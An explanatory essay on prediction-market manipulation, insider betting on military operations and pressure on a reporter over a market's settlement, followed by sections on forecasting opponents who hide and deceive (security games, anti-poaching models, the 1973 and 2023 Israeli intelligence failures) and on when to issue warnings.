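In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies about a 40% chance. Monthly trading on the two largest platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, grew from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026).

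A market's price is a public forecast, and some people want it to be wrong. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes how politicians have long bet on themselves to look like winners. In 2003 the US government cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned market on geopolitical events, amid fears that terrorists would use it to mislead. Stiglitz warned that such trading could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". But the market would not have let anyone bet on where or when terrorists would strike.

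Economists usually argue that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders. If an event has a 40% chance and someone pushes its price to 50 cents, a trader who knows this can pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event does not happen. That contract is worth 60 cents on average, so the trader gains 20% on average. In Hanson and Oprea's model (*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, 2009), the chance of such gains encourages traders to become better informed, so a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average. This holds if the other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants.

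Laboratory results on manipulation are mixed. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter paid some traders more when the market price was higher, but the other traders adjusted for this well enough that the price was no less accurate. In another experiment, determined manipulators with plenty of money ruined the price as a forecast, although the offers that no one had yet accepted remained informative.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on real questions. In each of 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where winnings could go to charity, they randomly chose to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or do nothing. Prices partly reverted, mostly within the first week, but the gap between the groups was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, or with a matching question on another platform, were harder to move. A follow-up using a currency that users could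 exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

The difference from the laboratory results probably comes from what the other traders know. If they have evidence of their own, they can tell that a price is wrong, but on an obscure question the price may be the best evidence they have. A five-point change looks plausible, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a much larger one would have been less persuasive. Manifold had only about 10,000 active users, which may have made its prices easier to move. But much of the older evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from markets that capped each trader at a few thousand dollars, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). In 2024, a single French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket. Small markets and very large bets could both distort the prices that researchers use to score AI systems.

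All this assumes that the event settles the bet fairly. A trader who bets against a false price gets paid when the truth comes out, but loses if the person on the other side of the bet controls the event or the record of it.

### Bets that change the event

*Big Players ravage prediction markets* (Koppl and Hanke, 2026) contrasts bets on hurricanes, which no trader can steer, with bets on interest rates, which US Federal Reserve officials set. An official with a vote on rates could bet $10,000 on an unlikely decision at 10 cents a contract and collect $100,000 if the committee makes that decision. Koppl and Hanke offer no evidence that any official has done this, but traders have been caught doing something similar with the price of Bitcoin.

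In February 2026 Polymarket began offering bets on whether Bitcoin would be higher or lower after five minutes. A trader could place a bet and then buy or sell enough Bitcoin in the final seconds to tip the result. Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was nearly even, when a push is most likely to decide the result. The price then partly reversed, as expected if traders had pushed it rather than responded to news.

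Dai and colleagues examined the tenth of periods with the heaviest last-second trading for their size. When that trading went against an outcome traders had thought 90–100% certain, the outcome failed to happen 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. A large late move against the favourite will cause upsets whatever its motive, which explains some of this gap. It explains the profits less easily. The 821 accounts that gained in these periods made $8.2 million in them over two months, and broke even the rest of the time. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

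The best evidence came from a change in the rules. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling these bets on an average price, and it soon set the averaging window to the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push had a sixth of its former effect. In the 79 days before the change, the accounts that Dai and colleagues identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in the suspect periods. In the next 79 days they made $8,000. Fifteen-minute bets had little of this problem even under the old rule, because Bitcoin has more time to move away from the starting price by itself.

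### Bets that reveal secrets

A soldier who knows about a raid can bet on it without affecting whether it happens, but the bet moves a public price that the enemy can read.

On 28 February 2026, in the hours before the United States and Israel struck Iran, six newly created Polymarket accounts bought contracts on a strike at prices as low as 10 cents. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that together they made about $1.2 million. One of them placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. In January another account had made a profit of about $485,000 by betting $38,500 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours before US forces took him. In April US prosecutors charged an army master sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about the Venezuelan operation to make about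 $409,881 in thirteen trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes this as the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market.

Individual cases can't show how common the practice is. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked at every Polymarket market that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defined a longshot as a bet of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. Longshots won 14% of the time across all subjects and 52% of the time on military and defence questions.

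That is far too many if prices were right and the bets were independent. But bets on the same war win or lose together, so a few surprise attacks could account for many of the wins. Traders who read the news quickly also profit between an event and the market's closing. The collective itself notes that many longshots can win because the public misjudged an event, as with Trump's victory in 2024.

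Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets for suspicious trader-market pairs. They flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than expected. Profitability was one of the five signs they used to flag a trader, so part of that win rate comes from how they selected the pairs. They say they can't rule out coincidence but think the patterns are unusual enough to deserve scrutiny.

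In August 2026 the collective narrowed the search to specialised accounts that had won at least 75% of their longshots. *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* (2026) identified 152 such accounts in military markets, with more than $8 million in winnings. More than half of the specialised accounts had placed their first longshot within two days of opening. Large traders and automated accounts then copied them. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes two copycats who followed one such account before the bombing of Iran, staking $200,000 and $100,000. The copying turns one insider's modest bet into a visible price jump.

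Insider trading can make the price a better forecast. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called it "sort of an inevitability" with "a lot of benefits", according to Quartz. Civilians may benefit. ForkLog quotes an analyst as saying that during the strikes on Iran, people checked Polymarket before deciding whether to sleep in a shelter. But if the defenders also check, they can move their aircraft or commanders, and the attacker may call off the raid. The price would then look like a false alarm, even though it had reflected a real plan.

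### Pressure on the person who records the event

On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile exploded in woodland about 500 metres from homes near Beit Shemesh, outside Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported in a few lines that it had hit open ground and hurt nobody. He did not know that Polymarket was taking bets on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The rules excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted, even if their debris did damage, so people who had bet against a strike needed the explosion to have come from an intercepted missile.

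In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026), Fabian describes what followed. Strangers sent him polite emails asking for a correction, and he answered that the military had told him it was a warhead. Someone then circulated a forged screenshot in which he appeared to agree that it was debris. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. By the weekend, a man calling himself Haim was sending Fabian countdowns and details about Fabian's family. He wrote that if Fabian cost the bettors $900,000, they would spend at least as much "to finish you".

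Fabian went to the police and kept his report as it was. He told the Washington Post that he had considered giving in because the detail "doesn't really matter", but he reasoned that the bettors would come back with more demands (the article also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats*, 2026). Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts and promised to give their details to the authorities.

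According to the Post's analysis, about $200,000 was at stake when the day ended. Polymarket kept the market open while users argued over the result, and they bet another $7 million. (Fabian put the total at more than $14 million.) The rules favoured those who had bet against a strike if nobody could confirm one within 48 hours, and the military's daily report had not mentioned one. Holders of a cryptocurrency token, most of them anonymous, vote to decide disputed results. Late bettors were therefore forecasting the vote, and one reporter's sentence was among the best evidence the voters had.

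### How platforms and regulators have responded

Kalshi and Polymarket announced bans on insider trading on 23 March 2026, although the gambling-law scholar I. Nelson Rose notes that their terms already prohibited it. A ban is hard to enforce when a platform doesn't know who its users are, and Polymarket's international site did not require users to identify themselves. The change to a 60-second average worked better because it removed the profit from manipulation without anyone having to find the manipulators.

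In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates Kalshi and similar exchanges. In early 2026 the CFTC confirmed that its anti-fraud rules cover prediction markets and fined two people, one of them a political candidate, for trading on inside information. Mitts and Ofir describe gaps in the law. Insider-trading law was written for securities, and most of these contracts probably aren't securities. Wire-fraud charges require the stolen information to have had commercial value to its owner, which is hard to show for a military plan. Traders can move to whichever platform has the weakest rules.

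The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains that US law lets the CFTC bar contracts involving war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. On 4 December 2026 the commission approved a rule on how it will use that power. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination. For other contracts under review, it will weigh the value of the information in the price against the risks of manipulation, leaks and unreliable settlement. If the commission issues no order by the end of the review, the exchange may keep offering the contract.

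A separate rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities and begin new reporting on 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. That should make a soldier with an account on a regulated exchange easier to find. Neither rule does much about an offshore platform, where most of the suspicious military bets appeared. Rejecting war contracts also removes market prices, which for many conflicts are the only public estimate of the odds.

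### Writing questions that are hard to tamper with

A forecasting question needs protection from interference whenever someone gains from the answer, even if nobody can bet on it. A company whose bonus scheme depends on a forecast has a reason to influence how the question is settled, and so does a forecaster whose reputation depends on one. The following rules reduce what a person can gain by interfering or make interference harder.

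- Prefer outcomes that many people decide, such as elections, or that nobody does, such as storms. The collective rated the risk highest for decisions by institutions such as armies and central banks, where many people know the plan but few make it.
- Settle on an average or a total over a period, so that nobody can decide the result with one late push.
- Avoid exact dates. In a sample of 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the collective found an average price of 10 cents for questions about a single day and 43 cents for periods longer than a week. A winning $1,000 bet earned about $9,000 on the first kind and $1,325 on the second, so an insider gains far more from the exact date.
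- Make the payoff rise gradually. If 100,000 contracts each pay $1 when a rain gauge records over 50 millimetres, changing the reading from 49.9 to 50.1 is worth $100,000. If each pays one cent per millimetre, the same change is worth $200.
- Name several sources and say what happens if they disagree. The sources must be truly independent, since three newspapers that quote the same reporter amount to one source. Polymarket's Bitcoin bets used prices averaged across several exchanges, and manipulators could still move the result.
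- Ask only for details that the sources normally record. Fabian said he would not usually follow up on whether a harmless blast came from a warhead or debris.
- Fix the time at which the sources' reports count, and ignore later corrections unless the question allows for them. Otherwise there is always a reason to press for one more edit.
- Stop the betting when the event period ends. No one should be able to raise the stakes while the answer is in dispute.
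- Choose judges who have no stake in the result, and publish their reasons.
- Cap the amount anyone can win below what it would cost to bribe or frighten the easiest person to reach.

The Beit Shemesh question broke most of these rules. A better version would ask on how many days in March an Iranian missile or drone hit or exploded on Israeli soil, whether or not Israel had intercepted it. A day would count only if at least two of three named organisations, each with its own staff on the ground, had published reports of this by 7 April. A contract would pay one thirty-first of a dollar for each day counted, so the dispute over 10 March would have been worth about three cents a contract instead of a dollar, and no single reporter could have settled it.

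The better version is less useful to a family deciding whether to sleep in a shelter on 10 March, who need a forecast for that night. It also doesn't prevent leaks, since an officer who knows that a month of attacks is coming can still bet on a high count. When a few people know the plan, the safest course is to keep the question off public markets and put it to forecasters who can't trade on the answer.

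## Forecasting an opponent who hides and deceives

An opponent can guess a forecast even if it is kept private. Each side can try to outguess the other, like Holmes and Moriarty in Morgenstern's example. Game theory shows where this mutual guessing can settle, and how accurate a forecaster can then be.

### The limit on accuracy

Suppose an attacker can raid site A or site B, and the defender has enough guards for only one. A raid on an unguarded site gains the attacker 2 at A or 1 at B, and the defender loses the same amount. A raid on a guarded site gains nothing. If the defender always guards A, the attacker will raid B, and if the defender always guards B, the attacker will raid A. Any fixed plan fails once the attacker works it out, so the defender needs a mixed strategy, which means choosing which site to guard at random, with well-chosen odds.

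Let g be the probability that the defender guards A. A raid on A gains 2(1 − g) on average, and a raid on B gains g. If one gain were larger, the attacker would always choose that raid, so the defender does best by making the gains equal. Solving 2(1 − g) = g gives g = 2/3, and either raid then gains 2/3 on average.

The attacker reasons the same way. If a is the probability of raiding A, the defender expects to lose 1 − a by guarding A and 2a by guarding B. These losses are equal when a = 1/3. The attacker raids the richer site only a third of the time because the guards are there more often. Neither side can do better by changing only its own odds.

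A forecaster who knows all of this, but not how the attacker's random choice came out, can do no better than to give a 1/3 chance of a raid on A. The expected Brier score is

1/3 × (2/3)² + 2/3 × (1/3)² = 2/9 ≈ 0.222,

hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A longer record of past raids would not help. Only evidence about the actual choice would, such as a spy's report or the sight of raiders on the road to A, and that is the evidence an attacker tries to hide or fake.

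The best possible score depends on the stakes. If A were worth 9 instead of 2, the attacker would raid it only a tenth of the time and the best possible score would be 0.09, but the forecast would still be the same number every day.

The defender can manage without a forecast, because guarding A two thirds of the time holds the average loss to 2/3 whatever the attacker does.

### Opponents with habits

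Real attackers are often more predictable than this. They may not know where the guards are, or they may prefer a site because it is close to home. If the attacker raids A 90% of the time because it is near a road, a forecaster who knows this can score 0.09, and a defender who always guards A cuts the average loss from 2/3 to 0.1. But the attacker may then notice that raids on A keep failing and switch to B. How long a habit stays useful to the forecaster depends on how much the attacker can see and how hard it is to switch.

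Researchers call models of this kind security games. *GUARD* (2025), a set of test problems for such models, cites software that randomised patrols for the police at Los Angeles airport and for the US Federal Air Marshal Service. Attacks on airports and aircraft are too rare to show whether the forecasts behind a patrol plan are right. Poaching gives far more data, because poachers set snares in national parks every week and rangers record what they find.

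PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) predicts where poachers will strike and plans patrols. It learns how poachers behave from past data instead of assuming a fully rational opponent (*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, 2019). In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested the predictions in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They picked areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, sorted them by predicted risk, and sent rangers there without telling them each area's predicted risk.

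In Murchison Falls, rangers found signs of poaching in 23 of 54 high-risk cells (squares one kilometre across) and 3 of 23 low-risk cells. But they had walked about twice as far in each high-risk cell, perhaps because they could tell which areas looked promising. Per kilometre walked, they found slightly more in the medium-risk cells than in the high-risk ones. The first Cambodian trial gives much better evidence that the model can distinguish risky areas from safe ones. The distances walked were similar, and rangers found poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk cells, 5 of 40 medium-risk cells and none of 36 low-risk cells.

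In one month of the Cambodian test, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the usual 200 or 300. This figure is less convincing because funding, staff and season also change from month to month. Xu and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier trial in another park.

These trials lasted a few months in places that rangers had rarely visited, so they mostly tested the forecasts before poachers could react to the patrols. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) examined that reaction using patrol records from 2010 to 2016. In Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, the odds of finding poaching in a cell were about a quarter lower if rangers had patrolled it one standard deviation more than usual during the previous year, after allowing for current patrols. Removing snares seemed to deter poachers more than walking past did, which makes sense because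 poachers seldom see rangers but do notice missing snares. Part of that difference may not be due to deterrence, since a cell tends to look better after an unusually bad year anyway.

The study reports almost identical estimates for Murchison Falls, some matching to three decimal places. That would be surprising in separate data from such different parks, so it is safer to treat the result as coming from one park.

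Poaching also rose in cells next to those where rangers had been active. A risk map that rangers follow therefore becomes less accurate, because poachers move towards the areas it marked as safe. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, present a method for planning patrols without knowing how strongly poachers react. For each patrol plan, the method finds the reaction under which that plan falls furthest short of the best possible plan, then chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case shortfall. They tested it in simulations built on the Ugandan data. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) describes a newer prediction model and planned trials in Uganda and Nigeria that will keep patrol effort similar across risk groups.

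### How an opponent devalues a sign

Intelligence analysts seldom have enough attacks to learn from, so they rely on indicators, which are observable signs, such as a reserve call-up, that are more likely if an attack is coming than if it is not. An indicator's value depends on both probabilities.

Suppose an attack follows 5% of tense periods, and an analyst sees troops massing before 90% of attacks but in 10% of periods that stay quiet. In 1,000 tense periods, the analyst sees troops massing before 45 of the 50 attacks and in 95 of the 950 quiet periods. When the analyst sees troops massing, the chance of attack is therefore 45 / (45 + 95), or 32%.

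The opponent can now stage enough exercises that troops mass in 60% of quiet periods. The number of quiet periods with massed troops rises from 95 to 570, so seeing troops mass raises the chance of attack only to 45 / (45 + 570), or 7%. The opponent could instead hide its preparations for half of the attacks where they would otherwise have been visible.

| What the opponent does | Sign seen before attacks | Sign seen in quiet periods | Chance of attack if seen | Chance of attack if not seen |
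|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Stages exercises | 90% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Hides some preparations | 45% | 10% | 19% | 3.1% |

The exercises help the opponent whether or not the analyst updates the old figures. An analyst who keeps using them will raise repeated false alarms, and one who updates them will learn little from seeing troops mass.

Opponents often find it easier to mislead observers than to hide from them. Grabo (2002), a veteran US warning analyst, argues in *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook written in the early 1970s, that nobody can conceal preparations for a major military operation. Attackers therefore usually offer an innocent explanation, most often that the troops are "on maneuvers". They can also flood the other side with false reports, which works on both people and AI systems that read the news.

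Exercises can also mislead analysts who count signs, because a single exercise masses troops, moves ammunition forward and cancels officers' leave. If these three signs always occur together, they are worth no more than one, and the chance of attack is still 32%. An analyst who treats them as independent, each as strong as the original sign, will put the chance at 97%.

American intelligence agencies began compiling lists of indicators in about 1948. Grabo describes three sources for them: what any country must do before a war, the opponent's known doctrine, and what the opponent did in its last crisis. Even before a major war, an opponent may do only a small fraction of the things on the list, and analysts will see even fewer. She cautions that ticking off items has never produced a warning.

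Indicators are also better at showing whether an attack is likely than when it will come. One Soviet regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May 1968 and then had to hand it back. The invasion of Czechoslovakia did not begin until the night of 20 August.

### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover land they had lost in 1967. About four fifths of Israel's army were reservists, and its plans relied on at least two days' notice to call them up. Military intelligence had promised in writing that five or six days' notice was much more likely. Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the failure, describes how Israel had only a few hours' notice, despite having some of the best intelligence any country has had about an enemy.

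Israeli analysts relied on a set of assumptions they called "the Concept". It came largely from Ashraf Marwan, a spy for Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, and the son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser. Marwan reported that President Anwar Sadat would not fight without Arab allies, aircraft that could bomb Israeli air bases, and Scud missiles to deter Israel from bombing Cairo. The analysts also assumed that the Arab armies, being so much weaker than Israel's, would not start a war for years.

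Marwan's report seems to have been accurate when he made it. Later in 1973 he told Mossad that Sadat had changed his mind and now thought Soviet anti-aircraft missiles could protect an army that crossed the Suez Canal and advanced about five miles. The Soviet Union also delivered the Scuds in August, but the analysts kept the Concept.

Israeli intelligence was also watching for the wrong opening move. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, explains that Egypt's doctrine, adopted from the Soviet Union, called for starting a war by bombing the enemy's air force. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, therefore watched Egyptian airfields and judged that Egypt could not act before the winter. The Egyptians expected to lose too many aircraft in such a campaign, so they planned to start with a ground crossing. They made this change for military reasons, and it would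 have misled Zeira even if they had known nothing about his indicators.

The exercises, by contrast, were meant to mislead. Since the late 1960s Egypt had held yearly exercises that rehearsed a canal crossing, and Israeli analysts had grown used to seeing troops surge to the canal and then go home. When a spring exercise ended in May 1973, much of the artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the canal. The next exercise, Tahrir 41, was scheduled for 1 to 7 October. Egypt called up reservists, cancelled leave and moved ammunition forward, all of which an exercise could explain. On 4 October it announced the release of 20,000 reservists.

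Very few Egyptians knew that war was coming. When Israel later surveyed 4,000 captured soldiers, only one had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th, and 95% had learned of it on the morning of the 6th. A spy in an ordinary unit would have sincerely reported that the preparations were an exercise.

Syria had increased its forward tanks from 250 in May to 850, and its anti-aircraft batteries from 2 to 31. Israeli analysts attributed this buildup to fear, since Israel had shot down 13 Syrian aircraft on 13 September. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join in. Senior officers dismissed his warning as vague.

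Each explanation was reasonable by itself. But a joint war plan would produce both an Egyptian exercise and a Syrian scare that large. If they were instead unrelated, and each had a one-in-ten chance of occurring in a quiet month, the chance of both at once was only one in a hundred.

Then Soviet aircraft began flying the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers out of both countries. An exercise could not explain the evacuation, and Israel had intercepted a call in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow said the Soviets expected an attack. On 5 October military intelligence produced a 43-paragraph appraisal that still gave war a "low probability". Military intelligence had also rated war unlikely during a scare that May, and had been right.

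Early on 5 October Marwan sent Mossad the code word for war. The head of Mossad flew to London to meet him and passed on the warning at 3.40 the next morning, Israeli time. Marwan expected the attack at 6 p.m., the hour set in the war plan he knew, but Egypt and Syria had moved it to 2 p.m. Israel ordered only a partial call-up that morning, and 2,656 Israelis died in the war. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed a "doctrinaire adherence" to the Concept.

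Copple points out that Egypt only had to create enough doubt to delay the call-up by two days, and did not need complete surprise.

### October 2023

Fifty years later Hamas broke through the barrier around Gaza and attacked southern Israel. Israel again had the enemy's plan, known as Jericho Wall, but Copple recounts that officials in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had dismissed it 14 months earlier as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* attributes the failure partly to deception by Hamas.

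In 1973, Israeli analysts knew what forces Egypt had but doubted that it would use them. In 2023, they doubted both that Hamas could carry out an attack like that of October 7 and that it would accept the likely retaliation. Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, argues in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* that Israel knew Hamas extremely well. Its detailed knowledge of Gaza allowed it to strike back quickly, but had not shaped its view of what Hamas intended.

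On its own, an opponent's plan is weak evidence of what they will do, because armed groups keep many plans they never use. Analysts can learn more by working out which steps in the plan need expensive or visible preparation and watching for that preparation.

### What an analyst can do

One remedy is to list rival explanations and check how well each fits every piece of evidence. An analyst could have drawn up this table on the evening of 5 October 1973.

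| Evidence | If Egypt is exercising and Syria is afraid | If both are about to attack | Could Egypt and Syria fake it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian troops at the canal | Expected | Expected | Yes, under cover of a yearly exercise |
| Announced release of 20,000 reservists | Expected | Expected, as a deception | Yes, with a press notice |
| 850 Syrian tanks near the Golan | Possible | Expected | No |
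| Soviet families leaving both countries | Very unlikely | Expected | No, since the Soviets decided it |

The table shows why the announced release of the reservists should have carried little weight. A country planning a surprise attack would want its enemy to see that announcement, so it was likely whether or not an attack was coming. Checking whether the men had actually gone home would have been more useful.

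Signs that are hard to fake, or outside the opponent's control, deserve the most weight. Sadat complained afterwards that the Soviet evacuation showed a lack of confidence in his army, so he almost certainly did not arrange it as a ruse. If such an evacuation happens before 30% of attacks and in 1% of quiet periods, seeing one would raise the probability of attack in the staged-exercise example from 7% to about 70%.

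Grabo similarly tells analysts to set aside reports of uncertain origin, build a small base of established facts, and "keep your eyes on the hardware". States seldom pay for a large build-up unless they are prepared to use it, though the threat alone may get them what they want. An opponent who talks peace while moving more troops forward should arouse suspicion.

An analyst can be so suspicious that no evidence could refute their theory, for example if they take troop movements as a sign of attack and quiet as a sign that the enemy is hiding one. Writing down in advance what evidence would lower the probability of an attack guards against this.

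Analysts should also keep their indicator lists secret and change them, since an opponent who knows the list can stage some items and avoid others. But nobody knows how often a new indicator appears in quiet periods, so analysts should start measuring that before they need it. Secrecy can also keep information from people who could use it. Copple notes that before Pearl Harbor, the US Navy did not share its war warning with the army's intelligence staff in Hawaii.

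### Do the techniques work?

The method of rival explanations has a formal version, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which intelligence agencies teach. Experiments with professional analysts have been discouraging. In 2018 the psychologists David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who worked without it. Those who had learned it were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging across analysts, cut the error by more than half.

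In 2019 Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some of its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, and it may have made judgements less consistent. Neither experiment included an opponent who planted evidence, so they do not show whether the table above would have helped in 1973. They suggest that analysts who fill in such a table still need to estimate how likely each sign is in war and in peace, and that several analysts should make those estimates separately.

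Organisational remedies have mostly been tested in real crises. The Agranat Commission wanted Mossad and the foreign ministry to develop their own analysis so they could challenge military intelligence. But in Lebanon in 1982, according to Brookings, military intelligence held back because it was reluctant to contradict Mossad's trust in its Christian allies, who then massacred Palestinian civilians. Israeli intelligence also created a "devil's advocate" system, in which analysts argue against the prevailing view. Bar thinks it improved debate and still recommends it, although it did not prevent the surprise of 2023.

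The political scientist Richard Betts had predicted such disappointments. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that devil's advocacy and similar reforms either were impractical, because leaders have so little time, or created new problems. If every view gets equal backing, for example, mistaken arguments gain strength along with correct ones.

### Is surprise inevitable?

Betts concluded that organisational reform cannot eliminate intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay. His later book, *Surprise Attack* (1982), places most of the blame on political leaders who disbelieve the warnings they receive. The strategist Michael Handel, writing about 1973, was also pessimistic about preventing surprise, but thought its lessons could soften the effects. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, goes further and finds that every surprise a state attempted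 in the 20th century succeeded.

Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, replies that intelligence services should try to prevent surprise instead of accepting it as nearly inevitable. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine supports him. American and British intelligence warned of it three months ahead, and Copple reports that Russian field hospitals near the border were a further sign days before. Yet the invasion surprised Germany and France because they did not believe President Putin was serious, as Betts would expect.

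Gat's perfect record is less decisive than it looks, since historians may never learn of an attack that was called off because the other side mobilised. The historian Avi Shlaim, whom Betts quotes, made a similar point about 1973.

The answer also depends on what counts as surprise. Grabo cites a study by Barton Whaley, who found that deceivers nearly always succeeded, even against expert victims. But his cases include surprise about the place, time, strength or style of an attack, as well as whether it would come at all. Before the Tet offensive of 1968 in Vietnam, for example, the Americans expected attacks but misjudged their scale, timing and some of their targets. A defender will almost always be surprised by something, just as the defender in the two-site game will sometimes guard the wrong site, but it is much less clear that the war itself must come as a surprise.

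Defenders can prepare for attacks they think unlikely. Grabo notes that routinely dispersing the fleet at Pearl Harbor would have saved it even if every assessment of Japan's intentions had been wrong. Copple wants military planners to act on ambiguous signs rather than wait for unmistakable warning. In September 1973 Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, thought war unlikely, but after a warning from King Hussein he began sending a second armoured brigade to the Golan Heights. The brigade doubled the number of Israeli tanks there, and Brookings credits it with averting defeat on that front.

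## Deciding whether and how to issue a warning

A warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm, because no attack follows in either case. This is called the warning paradox. Dayan's extra brigade on the Golan proved its worth only because Syria attacked. If Syria's generals had noticed it and decided not to attack, sending it would have seemed unnecessary. The Defense Post's *The Warning Dilemma*, by a US intelligence analyst, gives another example. An informant reports that terrorists plan to attack a concert, the police send more officers, and the concert passes quietly. Either the tip was false or the attackers saw the police and gave up.

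### Working out whether to mobilise

Suppose a neighbour has a 30% chance of attacking, and mobilising the army would cut that to 10%. Mobilising causes a loss of 5 units, and an attack causes a loss of 100 if the army is unprepared or 40 if it is ready. The government's expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30 if it does nothing and 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 9 if it mobilises.

The government should clearly mobilise, even though no attack will follow in nine out of ten such cases. In seven of those nine, there would have been no attack anyway, and in the other two, mobilising prevented one. An auditor who recorded all nine as false alarms would be wrong about two, but could not tell which two without knowing the opponent's plans.

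Being ready accounts for more of the saving than deterrence does. If mobilising had no effect on the neighbour, the expected loss would still fall from 30 to 17. If mobilising always cuts the risk of attack by two-thirds, it is worth doing whenever that risk would otherwise be above about 6%. At that threshold, the neighbour would not attack after 98% of mobilisations.

The cost of 5 applies only if the army can soon go home. If one month of mobilisation costs 5 and the danger lasts for six, staying mobilised costs 30 and the expected loss rises to 34, which is worse than doing nothing. An opponent with a large standing army can exploit this by staying ready for longer than the defender can afford to. Cheaper steps, such as dispersing aircraft or moving a regular brigade, can be kept up for longer and suit a vague warning better.

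### When mobilising provokes the opponent

The neighbour may strike first if it takes the call-up for preparations to attack. In the table, the costs stay the same and only the neighbour's reaction changes. The expected loss from doing nothing is 30 throughout.

| Effect of mobilising | Chance of attack afterwards | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deters | 10% | 9 |
| None | 30% | 17 |
| Provokes | 60% | 29 |
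| Provokes strongly | 80% | 37 |

With these figures, mobilising is worthwhile unless it pushes the chance of attack above 62.5%, because a prepared army loses so much less. The threshold falls if readiness helps less. If a prepared army lost 80 in an attack instead of 40, mobilising would be a mistake if it raised the chance of attack above about 31%. The margin is also thin when the original danger is small. If the chance of attack starts at 10%, with the other figures unchanged, mobilising is a mistake if it raises that chance above 12.5%.

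A warning that provokes an attack also looks more accurate than one that deters an attack. In the third row of the table, six out of ten warnings come true, but half of those attacks would not have happened without the mobilisation.

In *Strategic Warning*, an article from the early 1970s, Grabo recounts how Egypt closed the Gulf of Aqaba to Israeli shipping in May 1967, both sides mobilised, and Israel struck first on 5 June. Mobilisation was only one of the pressures towards war, but a country that has called its workers into the army has to use them or send them home before long. A government can reduce the risk of provoking an opponent by choosing measures that are useless for attacking, such as evacuating border villages, and by privately telling the opponent their purpose.

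### False alarms and lost credibility

When no attack follows a warning, leaders may also become less likely to act on the next one. At an 8% chance of attack, mobilising lowers the expected loss from 8 to about 6.1, a reduction of 1.9. Acting on a later warning of a 30% chance would lower the expected loss by 21. If the first warning comes to nothing and this makes leaders 10 percentage points less likely to act on the second, the expected loss rises by 2.1. That is more than the 1.9 gained by acting on the first warning, so the first was not worth issuing.

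Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, describes the same conflict at the agency. Analysts must warn early enough for officials to act, and credibly enough to persuade them. If they wait until a threat is imminent, they are usually too late, but if they warn earlier, without hard evidence, officials may not believe them.

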